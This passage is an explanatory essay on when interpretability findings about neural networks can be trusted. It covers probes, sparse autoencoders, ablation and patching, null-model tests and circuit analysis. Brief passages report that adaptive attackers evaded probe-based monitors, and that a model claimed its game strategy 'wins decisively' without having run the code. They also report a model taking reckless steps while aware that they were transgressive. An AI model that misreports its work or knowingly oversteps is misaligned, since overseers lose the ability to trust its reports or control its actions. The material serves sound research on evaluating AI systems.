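# When interpretability findings become dependable knowledge about neural networks

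## What does an interpretability finding claim, and what does it mean to rely on it?

In interpretability research, machine-learning researchers study the insides of trained neural networks to try to work out how they produce their outputs. An interpretability finding is a claim about what happens inside such a network, based on measuring or changing its internal activity. A researcher might report that one neuron responds to curves in pictures, or that a few components together carry out a step of arithmetic. AI companies now use findings like these to investigate incidents, screen user requests and help decide whether a new model is fit for release, so what a given finding has shown now has practical consequences.

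### How a network computes

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. If x is the input and a(l) is the numbers that layer l produces, then a(0) = x and a(l) = f_l(a(l−1)), where f_l is the calculation layer l performs. The last layer produces the output, which for a language model is a score for each possible next token. The numbers between the input and the output are called activations. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token position has its own list of activations, and components called attention heads move information from one position to another.

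The functions f_l contain millions to trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets them automatically, adjusting them repeatedly to improve the outputs on a large set of examples, but it doesn't produce a description of how the finished calculation works. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms that result. These mechanisms can be odd, as when a small transformer learned to do modular addition (adding as on a clock face) with a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

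### The units and the tools

A neuron is one unit of a layer, and its activation is a single number. Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes them less natural units of study than they seem. A famous neuron in an image model fired for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated features. Cammarata disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, presented as a working hypothesis. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic examples and that most neurons in modern language models have one main function.

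A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, often as a direction in activation space. A list of d activations is a point h in d-dimensional space, a direction is an arrow v of length one, and the dot product v·h measures how far h lies along v. If that number is high for text with some property and low for text without it, the direction tracks the property. Researchers use the word "feature" for both the arrow and the property. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, recommend distinguishing the two, because which properties a network represents and what inside it represents them are separate questions.

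A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on labelled examples to read a property from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that learns to reconstruct each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. Its training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on how much of the list is active at once. People or language models then name each feature based on what activates it. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that a researcher claims carries out a particular task.

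In an intervention, researchers change a network's internal activity and measure the effect on its output. Ablation removes a part of the network, usually by setting its activity to zero or to an average. To remove a single direction, given by a unit vector v, from an activation h, researchers replace h with h − (v·h)v. Patching replaces h with h*, the corresponding activation from a run on a second input. Patching only along v gives h + (v·h* − v·h)v. Steering adds a multiple of v to the activation, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength.

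### Five claims about one direction

Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for a direction that tracks whether a film review is positive. They studied models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which is small compared with today's commercial systems. They wrote template reviews with either praising or damning words and used five methods to compute a direction from the activations on the adjectives. The simplest method subtracts the average activation for negative words from the average for positive ones. In the first layer of the smallest GPT-2, the five directions were roughly the same, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical and a random direction scored at most 0.02.

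One can say at least five things about such a direction, in rising order of strength:

1. An observer can read sentiment from it.
2. The network uses it.
3. It plays a stated role in the computation.
4. It belongs to a described mechanism.
5. The same mechanism exists in other networks.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar division from the history of neuroscience, where researchers faced the same gaps between what they had measured in a brain and what they wanted to conclude.

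The evidence that sentiment can be read from the direction is correlational. Tigges and colleagues computed v·h for ordinary web text and had GPT-4 label the tokens with the top and bottom 0.1% of values. The direction agreed with those labels 78% to 89% of the time, depending on the method. The values also changed with context. In most of 27 phrases with a negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the value at the negated word switched to the opposite sentiment between the first and tenth layers. But later parts of the network may not depend on these values, which could track sentiment only as a by-product of something else.

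To show that the model uses the sentiment direction, the researchers had to intervene on it. They took real film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and kept those that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8b classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. When they ablated the direction at every token and layer, accuracy fell to 62%, where guessing would give 50%. Ablating random directions changed accuracy by less than 1%. Patching in Pythia-1.4b also supported this. Swapping the value along the direction between paired phrases reversed the model's classification 53.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a random direction.

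The same patching results show why the first two claims should be kept separate. The 53.5% figure comes from a direction that the researchers had optimised for its effect on the output. A direction from an ordinary probe had the best reading score (89%, though measured in GPT-2) but reversed only 16.8% of verdicts.

Claiming that part of a network has a particular role requires more than showing that the network uses it. Hu and colleagues recount that silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts song immediately, yet a permanent lesion there causes only a temporary deficit, because the sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream. The immediate effect therefore does not show what the region contributes. To claim a role, a researcher has to name an operation and derive predictions from it. Tigges and colleagues proposed that the network gathers the sentiment of a clause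 at a neutral token after it, such as a comma, and uses that summary in later steps. If so, erasing the sentiment direction at commas alone should reduce accuracy, even though a comma has no sentiment of its own. Accuracy fell by 18 points, nearly half the loss from erasing the direction everywhere.

Another experiment used stories about characters who love or hate parties. When no filler followed the sentence stating the preference, patching the full stop had 0.29 times the effect of patching the sentence itself. With 22 tokens of irrelevant filler, the ratio was 1.15. This supports the idea of a summary more than the direction, because the patches replaced the whole activations at those positions, not just their components along the direction.

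Williams and colleagues, drawing on the philosophy of science, define a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. For template reviews in the smallest GPT-2, Tigges and colleagues described nine attention heads that work in three steps. The heads identify the adjective and the verb, write their sentiment onto the last occurrence of "movie", and then read from all three places to set the final prediction. Patching this circuit at the adjective and verb flipped 58.3% of predictions when limited to the sentiment direction, and 97% when it covered all directions. So the circuit contains most of the information that matters for the task, but a good part of that information lies outside the sentiment direction. The description is also incomplete, because the researchers looked almost exclusively at attention heads and hardly at the layers of neurons between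 them.

Sentiment directions and summarising turned up in several models, but the nine heads did not. When Pythia-2.8b processes the party stories, the important heads attend to commas and pass information on to the repeated name and the word "feels". Whether that is the same mechanism depends on how abstractly one describes it. Hu and colleagues expect that an algorithm will often stay fairly stable while the parts that carry it out change.

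Published wording often blurs these distinctions. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung ladder: association (does A go with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactual (for this input, would changing A have changed B?). They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. That count depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" as causal. Joshi and colleagues blame unsettled vocabulary more than unreliable results, but the vocabulary still matters because someone who acts on a finding usually has only the wording to rely on.

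### Relying on a finding

Relying on a finding means doing something that would be a mistake if the finding were false. This has become more common as research teams have changed their aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from reverse-engineering networks to solving practical problems, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic. The recurring uses are explaining an incident, editing a model, monitoring it in service and deciding whether to release it.

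Suppose a film site's model classifies a harsh review as positive, and an engineer explains that the sentiment direction registered sarcasm as enthusiasm. This explanation concerns one run of the network, and an average effect cannot establish it, because even the best direction in Pythia-1.4b failed to reverse the verdict in almost half the pairs. The engineer can run the same review again with the direction patched, which tests that one change, but according to Joshi and colleagues, the counterfactual also requires a model that specifies what stays fixed. Real investigations raise the same problem, with higher stakes. According to Lindsey, AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems, and inquiries into such behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

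Editing a model requires a claim about the role a direction plays in it. Suppose the site wants plot summaries unaffected by the reviewer's tone. Deleting the sentiment direction will work only if that direction carries little besides sentiment and the model has no other source of the same information. The ablation experiment is evidence against the second condition, because accuracy stayed 12 points above chance after the direction was removed. Joshi and colleagues distinguish how precisely different tasks require the underlying variables to be known. Yes-or-no classification requires knowing them only up to an affine transformation, which can mix the variables but keeps straight boundaries straight. Steering may need only the right subspace for a concept, whereas editing a piece of knowledge requires the individual elements inside it.

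Monitoring can work without an answer to the causal question. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained on the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to flag prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed. Such a probe is useful whether or not Gemini's own computation depends on what the probe reads, but it must stay accurate on the prompts that users actually send. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the team redesigned them, and the new designs did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. A monitor can therefore rest on the weakest of the five claims, but that claim must hold over a very wide range of inputs, including hostile ones.

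Release decisions use findings less directly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the assessment that accompanied Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, includes readings of internal activity as a check on the behavioural tests. The readings came from a natural language autoencoder, a tool introduced a few months earlier in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from that description. In one chat, the model being assessed wrote that its new game strategy "wins decisively" in its runs, though it had no way to run code. The description of its activations at that point included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session".

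Anthropic concluded that none of the behaviour patterns it found this way indicated significant misalignment. This conclusion supports release only if the descriptions are accurate, the search was wide enough to catch a serious problem, and the results carry over to the model on sale. The last condition is needed because every activation in the analysis came from an early snapshot taken during training. It is a modest version of the claim that the same mechanism exists in another network.

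In June 2026, Anthropic stated in the executive summary for Claude Mythos 5 that interpretability analyses indicated the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" when it takes certain reckless steps for a user. "Aware" could mean that the model's activations contain the information that the actions are transgressive, or that this information helps produce the behaviour. Someone deciding whether to release the model might well respond differently to the two.

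### Proposing a hypothesis and testing one

How far a claim can be relied on also depends on whether the researcher formed it before or after seeing the data. Exploratory work searches for patterns and proposes hypotheses, while confirmatory work starts with a hypothesis and tests it against data that could refute it. *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (2024) argues that the field needs both, and that most of its empirical work is treated as confirmatory when it is really exploratory. *On "Confirmatory" Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (2025) points out that researchers create overconfidence, intentionally or not, when they find a striking pattern, fit a hypothesis to it and report the two as a successful prediction. Interpretability is vulnerable to this because there is so much to search, and because automated scores for feature descriptions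 can be high even on random structure, as Joshi and colleagues note.

The sentiment study contains work of both kinds. Tigges and colleagues found their directions on template reviews and then tested them on natural ones. They also got the idea about commas from the circuit analyses before testing it on the Treebank reviews. Both tests could have failed. The patching figures, however, are the best results across all layers, so the 53.5% includes some selection. Tigges and colleagues warn that with small datasets and many settings and metrics, researchers can end up gaming their own measures. Selection could easily explain a gap of a few points, but it is unlikely to explain one as wide as 53.5% against 0.6%.

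One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish a dated plan before collecting data. Under the template in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), they specify the main outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it. They must also disclose how many prompts and which models they tried beforehand, because keeping a prompt that gave the expected pattern raises the risk of a false positive. An interpretability version would presumably list the layers, directions and metrics researchers tried.

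Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved tool for reading concepts from a model's intermediate layers. Readers are asked in the introduction to the update to treat its contents like a colleague's preliminary experiments at a lab meeting. An engineer could sensibly use such a result to choose what to examine next, but would need stronger evidence to clear a model for release, because a mistake there would be much more serious.

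## How can a finding be told apart from an artefact of the method?

An artefact is a result that a method would have produced even if what the researchers were looking for did not exist. One way to catch artefacts is to run the same analysis on something that certainly lacks what the researchers want to find, as brain researchers did with a fish in 2009.

### The dead salmon

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. Functional MRI divides the scanned volume into small blocks called voxels and records a signal from each one over time. The researchers tested 8,064 voxels for a change in signal while a photograph was displayed, and counted a voxel as active if p <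 0.001, a standard threshold. Sixteen voxels passed, some in a cluster inside the brain cavity.

At that threshold, a voxel with no real response has a one in a thousand chance of passing. Testing 8,064 voxels should therefore produce about eight false positives, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999^8064, or more than 99.9%. But neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false positives tend to cluster, which makes them look more like real brain activity.

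Statisticians call this the multiple comparisons problem. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here would lower it from 0.05 to about 0.000006. Bennett and colleagues used two less strict methods, one that limits the chance of any false positive and one that limits the expected share of false positives among the results. No voxel remained significant under either method, even when the researchers relaxed the limits to 25%. For the journal version of the study, they also counted how many brain-imaging papers corrected for multiple comparisons. In *NeuroImage*, 193 of the 260 relevant papers from 2008 (74%) did.

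Interpretability researchers can easily run as many tests as brain researchers do, because a network has many layers, thousands of neurons in each and often tens of thousands of SAE features. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) repeated the salmon experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. At each layer they averaged the activations over each sentence and computed principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They then tested whether each component correlated with the sentence's sentiment, without correcting for the number of tests, and some did at p < 0.05.

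The researchers deliberately left out the correction and don't expect these correlations to survive one. They also trained a probe on the same activations, and it predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it had not seen. This result is harder to dismiss as luck. A random network scrambles the words it receives, but a sentence containing "wonderful" still produces different activations from one containing "dreadful". The probe therefore found real information about sentiment, but that information came from the input words and not from anything the network had learned to compute.

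### Four kinds of failure

Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an interpretability result can go wrong:

- Estimation error. The result depends on the particular sample, random seed or settings, or on how many tests the researcher ran. The uncorrected correlations in the random BERT are an example.
- Misspecification. Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits the network badly. If a network arranged the months of the year around a circle, no single direction would track them well, however much data the researcher collected.
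- Non-identifiability. Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, for instance because the network has two routes to the same answer and either would be enough.
- A mismatch between measurement and claim. The researcher measures one quantity and draws a conclusion about another. Reporting a probe's accuracy as evidence that the network computes sentiment would be an example.

These problems need different remedies. Larger samples, repeated runs and corrections for multiple comparisons reduce estimation error. Researchers can reveal misspecification by reporting how badly their best explanation fits. Null models, such as the random BERT, expose many mismatches between measurement and claim because they show how high the measurement can be when the claim is false. Non-identifiability can remain after all these remedies, and Méloux and colleagues consider it the most fundamental of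 the four problems.

### Methods that explain random networks

Researchers were using random networks to find artefacts years before anyone compared them to the salmon. An early case involved saliency maps, heat maps that mark which parts of an input, usually a picture, mattered most to the network's output. Most are based on the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues applied a range of saliency methods to networks whose parameters they had reset to random values, and to networks trained on shuffled labels. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) recount in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that many of the methods produced nearly the same maps as they did for normally trained networks.

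Adebayo and colleagues also tried an edge detector, a filter that outlines shapes without using the network, and its pictures were often very similar to the saliency maps. Leavitt and Morcos explain that gradients naturally emphasise edges and that people find edges meaningful. A saliency map of a cat photo could therefore seem to explain how the network recognised the cat when it was largely an outline of the cat. Researchers had meanwhile applied saliency methods to medical images, where such a mistake could be dangerous.

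A flexible probe can also fail by learning a task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks to measure this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and trained a probe to predict the labels. Because the labels are random, the network would not have learned them, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised which word goes with which label. Hewitt and Liang subtracted the accuracy on the control task from the accuracy on the real one and called the difference selectivity. We can learn little about the network from a probe with high accuracy and low selectivity.

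Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive test of SAEs on random networks in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. One version replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. Another did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the input. A third was the model before its first training step. They also included a control on which any method should fail, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token, so a repeated word had a different input each time.

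Heap and colleagues then scored 100 features from each SAE with a standard automated procedure. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. The model is then given only that description and a set of passages with some tokens marked, and it predicts whether the marked tokens activate the feature. The score is the probability that it rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest, the randomised networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

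Part of the explanation may be that the input text is already sparse, since any particular word or topic is absent from most passages. Suppose an input is x = Dz, where the columns of D are directions and z is a long list of values that are mostly zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but leaves z the same, so an SAE can still find sparse structure that the network did not create. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In toy experiments with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found signs that sparse structure survives these steps and may even increase, but they leave open how much of their main result this explains.

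One measure did separate the trained networks from the random ones. For each feature, let p_t be the share of its total activation that falls on token t. The entropy H = −Σ p_t log p_t is zero if the feature responds to a single token and grows as its activation spreads over more tokens. In trained networks, entropy rose in the later layers, as expected if features there respond to more abstract properties. In random networks, it was generally lower and did not show this rise. Many features in the random networks apparently responded to a single word, such as "file", which makes it easy to write a description that scores well.

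Defenders of SAEs made much the same point in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a forum thread about the result. One commenter noted that all three random-network features shown in the paper's appendix responded to single tokens. Another blamed the evaluation methods and bet that features from random networks would be of much lower quality. Commenters also pointed out that Anthropic researchers had run this control on a one-layer model in 2023. They too had found many single-token features and could make little sense of the rest.

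Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained networks. Their paper was first titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title attributes the problem to the metrics, so the two sides now disagree about little. But the defence supports SAEs more than it supports published claims about them, because a high average score for feature descriptions is poor evidence that an SAE has found something the network learned.

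### Randomising the tool

Another test randomises part of the SAE and leaves the network unchanged. An SAE has an encoder, which decides when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds each feature's direction. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary SAEs with three versions whose training was restricted. In the first, the directions were random and stayed fixed throughout training. In the second, the directions could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to their random starting points. In the third, the encoder's weights stayed random, so chance largely decided which inputs activated each feature.

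The table gives results for one common type of SAE on a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Reconstruction is the share of the variance in the activations that the SAE reproduces. Concept reading is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the single most relevant feature, where guessing would give 0.50. Editing measures whether changing features can alter one fact about a subject, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

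| SAE | Reconstruction | Concept reading | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Random directions, fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Directions kept near a random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random encoder, fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues write that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but this is true only if one picks the best baseline for each measure. Fixed random directions come close on concept reading but do much worse at editing, while the reverse is true for directions near a random start. They also repeated the comparison on two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, with three runs each. The fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for concept reading and 20 of 30 for editing.

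The baseline that does best at editing is also only partly random, so its success is weak evidence of what random directions can do. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point w can be written as 0.8w + 0.6u, where u is a direction at right angles to w. Training can set u to any such direction, so the feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with something it has learned. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

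The concept-reading result is more worrying. With 73,728 features to choose from, some will line up with a given concept by chance, as in the salmon study, and the test picks the best one. Scores for feature descriptions were hardly more informative. The trained SAE scored 0.90 and the one with directions near a random start scored 0.88, although only about 30% of the features with a random encoder scored above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and explicitly not as a verdict on SAEs themselves. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin also found problems when auditing SAEBench, the standard set of tests. Two of the metrics performed so badly that Chanin advises against using them at all.

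A method can also miss things that are there, and null models can't reveal this. Korznikov and colleagues therefore built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and set the SAEs to look for the correct number of features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, three of four SAE designs reproduced 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike those in a real network, so these percentages may not apply to real networks. The experiment still shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that an SAE has found the right features.

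### A test against null models

Suppose a probe on a trained network classifies 82% of film reviews correctly. Comparing this with the 50% one would get by guessing is misleading, because a probe on a random network also beats 50%. Méloux and colleagues describe a test that makes the fairer comparison:

1. Choose the null model, for example the same architecture with every weight drawn at random.
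2. Create B copies, each with its own random weights.
3. Run the whole analysis on each copy and record its score, T_1 to T_B. This means the same texts, a newly trained probe and the same rules for choosing settings. A researcher who reported the best layer of the trained network must also take the best layer of each copy.
4. Count the copies that score at least as high as the trained network, add one, and divide by B + 1. The result is the p-value.

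The p-value is p = (1 + #{b : T_b ≥ T_obs}) / (B + 1), where T_obs is the trained network's score, T_b is the score of copy b, and B is the number of copies. If B = 20 and the copies score between 68% and 77%, none reaches the trained network's 82%, so p = 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. If one copy had scored 83%, p would have been 2/21, or about 0.095.

With 20 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21. If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be like one more random copy and would have a 1 in 21 chance of coming first. The p-value is therefore 1/21 whether it wins by one point or by thirty. Adding one to the count includes the trained network among the 21. Without this, p would be zero whenever no copy matched the trained network, which would imply certainty from only 20 samples. With 100 copies, the minimum falls to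 1/101, or about 0.0099.

Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of copies needed. A researcher who tests each of 12 layers separately and applies the Bonferroni correction needs p ≤ 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 copies. Testing each of 73,728 SAE features this way would take almost 1.5 million copies. Recording only the highest score in each network and comparing those scores needs far fewer copies. This is a single test, so 20 copies are enough to reach p ≤ 0.05.

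Méloux and colleagues ran the test with 100 random copies on three probing tasks. On sentiment, using 1,000 sentences, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did far better than guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, so a more sensitive test might have found a difference. On parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers do contain such information, as they point out, but much of it was already in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

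The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a Pythia model with 160 million parameters. Here the random copies kept the trained embeddings, so the test measured only what the later layers add. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. With random layers, this fell to about 38% by the end of the network. Trained layers did slightly better than random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the random copies' scores. The statistical evidence is overwhelming but the effect is fairly modest, so researchers should report the size of the difference along with the p-value.

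Testing probes against null models takes fairly little compute, since probes are quick to train and some null models need only one extra run of the network, or none. SAEs take much longer. Each SAE in Korznikov and colleagues' study took about 12 hours to train on one high-end graphics processor, so training 20 null copies would take ten days.

### What other null models test

Random weights are only one choice of null model, and other choices answer other questions.

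| What the researcher changes | What stays the same | What it means if the finding beats the null |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise all weights | Architecture and input | Training contributed to the result |
| Randomise all weights except the embeddings | What the network learned about single tokens | The later layers contributed |
| Randomise one block of layers | The rest of the trained network | That block contributed |
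| Shuffle the labels among the examples | The network and its activations | The activations carry information about the labels |
| Rotate the activations at random | Distances and angles between activations | The result depends on individual neurons |
| Use a partly trained checkpoint | Architecture and the earlier part of training | Later training contributed |

A finding can pass one of these tests and fail another. The probe on the random BERT would probably beat shuffled labels, since the activations carry information about sentiment, but a probe on random weights can't show that training contributed anything. Rotating the activations is a good test of the claim that one particular neuron stands for a concept, because rotation spreads that neuron's activity over all the others. It is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, which can read the same information from the rotated activations.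 Tigges and colleagues also used a null model in their sentiment study when they ablated random directions, which ruled out the possibility that removing any direction at all would have damaged the model's accuracy.

Méloux and colleagues call the correction of dead-salmon artefacts "a low bar". A trained network differs from a copy with random weights in many ways, and any of them might raise the score. For example, a probe for deception might be trained on honest and deceptive conversations that also differ in topic. If training has made topics easier to read from the activations, the probe could score higher on the trained network than on every random copy without responding to deception. Ruling this out would require a comparison in which the topics are the same and only the deception is missing, which takes much more thought to design than drawing random weights. Brain researchers face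 the same difficulty, because almost any living person looking at photographs would show more brain activity than a dead salmon, whether or not that person was thinking about anyone's emotions.

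## How is it shown that a network uses what was found inside it?

A probe can outperform every null model and still read information that the network never uses. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers have to change either what the network learns from or its activity while it runs.

### Readable but unused

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. From a large public dataset, they selected about 70,000 sentence pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help predict the answer. They trained other networks on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, then probed both kinds for the tense of new sentences. With one common design, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% for the network trained only on past-tense pairs and 82.9%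 for the one trained on mixed tenses, where guessing gives 50%.

Much of this information came from the word embeddings, which the researchers had taken from a model trained on other text. When the embeddings started out random, the probes scored only 61% to 64%, and again their accuracy depended little on whether tense could help with the task. An artificial task showed this more clearly. The researchers trained networks to detect whether two strings began with the same letter, and inserted the letter "c" into a random half of the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, although its presence gave no information about the correct answer. All these networks were simpler than transformers.

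Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) ran a more direct test on BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They erased a property from the activations in BERT's final layer and checked whether the model could still predict words. To erase the property, they trained a linear probe for it, removed the directions the probe relied on and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with 94% accuracy.

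| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could read where phrases start with 85% accuracy (always guessing the more common label gives 59%), yet erasing this information did no harm. Erasing parts of speech did far more damage than the random control. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but the evidence for that is weaker. Erasing them removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, leaving almost nothing, and the random control did nearly as much damage.

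The result for phrase starts applies only to the final layer, and BERT may well use this information earlier. The result also depends on the task. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing the information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while the random control lowered it to 57.5%.

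### Ablating and patching a circuit

Erasing a property can show that a network uses it, but working out how the network uses it takes many interventions. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used ablation and patching to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple rule for finding it is to collect the names, drop any that appears twice and output the one that is left.

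They measured performance by the logit difference, the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Over 100,000 such prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one, and it was positive for 99.3% of them. The task is still used as a benchmark. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% accuracy for GPT-2 small, a lower figure presumably because the right name there has to outscore every other word too.

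To ablate an attention head, Wang and colleagues replaced its activation with an average over similar sentences containing three different names. The average preserves what those sentences share, such as their grammar, but not which names appeared in the original sentence or that one of them was repeated. If the logit difference falls, later parts of the network relied on something the average lacks. The researcher still doesn't know what that was, or whether the head affects the output directly or through other heads. If nothing changes, the network may not use the head, or something else may have compensated for its loss.

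Researchers can patch an attention head by replacing its activation with the one it has on a prompt that differs in only one respect. If the output changes, the head carries information about that difference and later parts of the network respond to it. Path patching limits the change to chosen routes through the network. For example, researchers can change what a head sends directly to the output while every other head keeps its original activation. If the output changes, the head affects it without going through another head.

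Wang and colleagues began at the output and worked backwards. Using path patching, they found three heads in the late layers, which they called name movers, that strongly favoured the right name. These heads mostly attended to that name, and the researchers suspected that the heads copied whatever they attended to. To test this, they calculated what each head would output on 1,000 samples if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

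They then asked what makes the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Patching four heads in the middle layers shifted the name movers' attention towards "John", so these S-inhibition heads (S for subject) normally steer attention away from the repeated name. These heads depend on earlier heads that respond to the repetition. The complete circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, including two "negative" name movers that lower the score of the correct name.

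### Scoring the circuit

Wang and colleagues assessed the circuit by three criteria. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the same average with every head outside the circuit ablated.

- Faithfulness. The circuit should perform like the model, so |F(M) − F(C)| should be small. The gap was 0.46, which means the circuit achieved 87% of the model's logit difference.
- Completeness. The two should still match after both lose the same heads. For any set K of heads in the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. It was small when K was random or a whole group of similar heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09.
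- Minimality. Every head should matter. For each head v, there should be some set K for which removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score. Every head passed, but some changed the score by only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

Completeness is necessary because a network may have two routes to the answer, each sufficient on its own. A circuit containing only one route would be perfectly faithful, but if researchers ablate that route from both, the network still works and the circuit doesn't. The gap of 3.09 therefore means the published circuit leaves out something substantial.

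The researchers also tried a smaller circuit without the negative name movers and some rarely active heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, so by that measure it was better than the full circuit. It did worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads, though the worst-case search found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

The description also led to a successful prediction, which is better evidence that it is right. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating the right name as well should make it choose the wrong name more often. The researchers added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", and the share of prompts on which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. When the added sentence repeated the wrong name, "John", instead, the share was 0.4%. They note that someone could have thought of this test without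 knowing the circuit.

### How the score depends on the method

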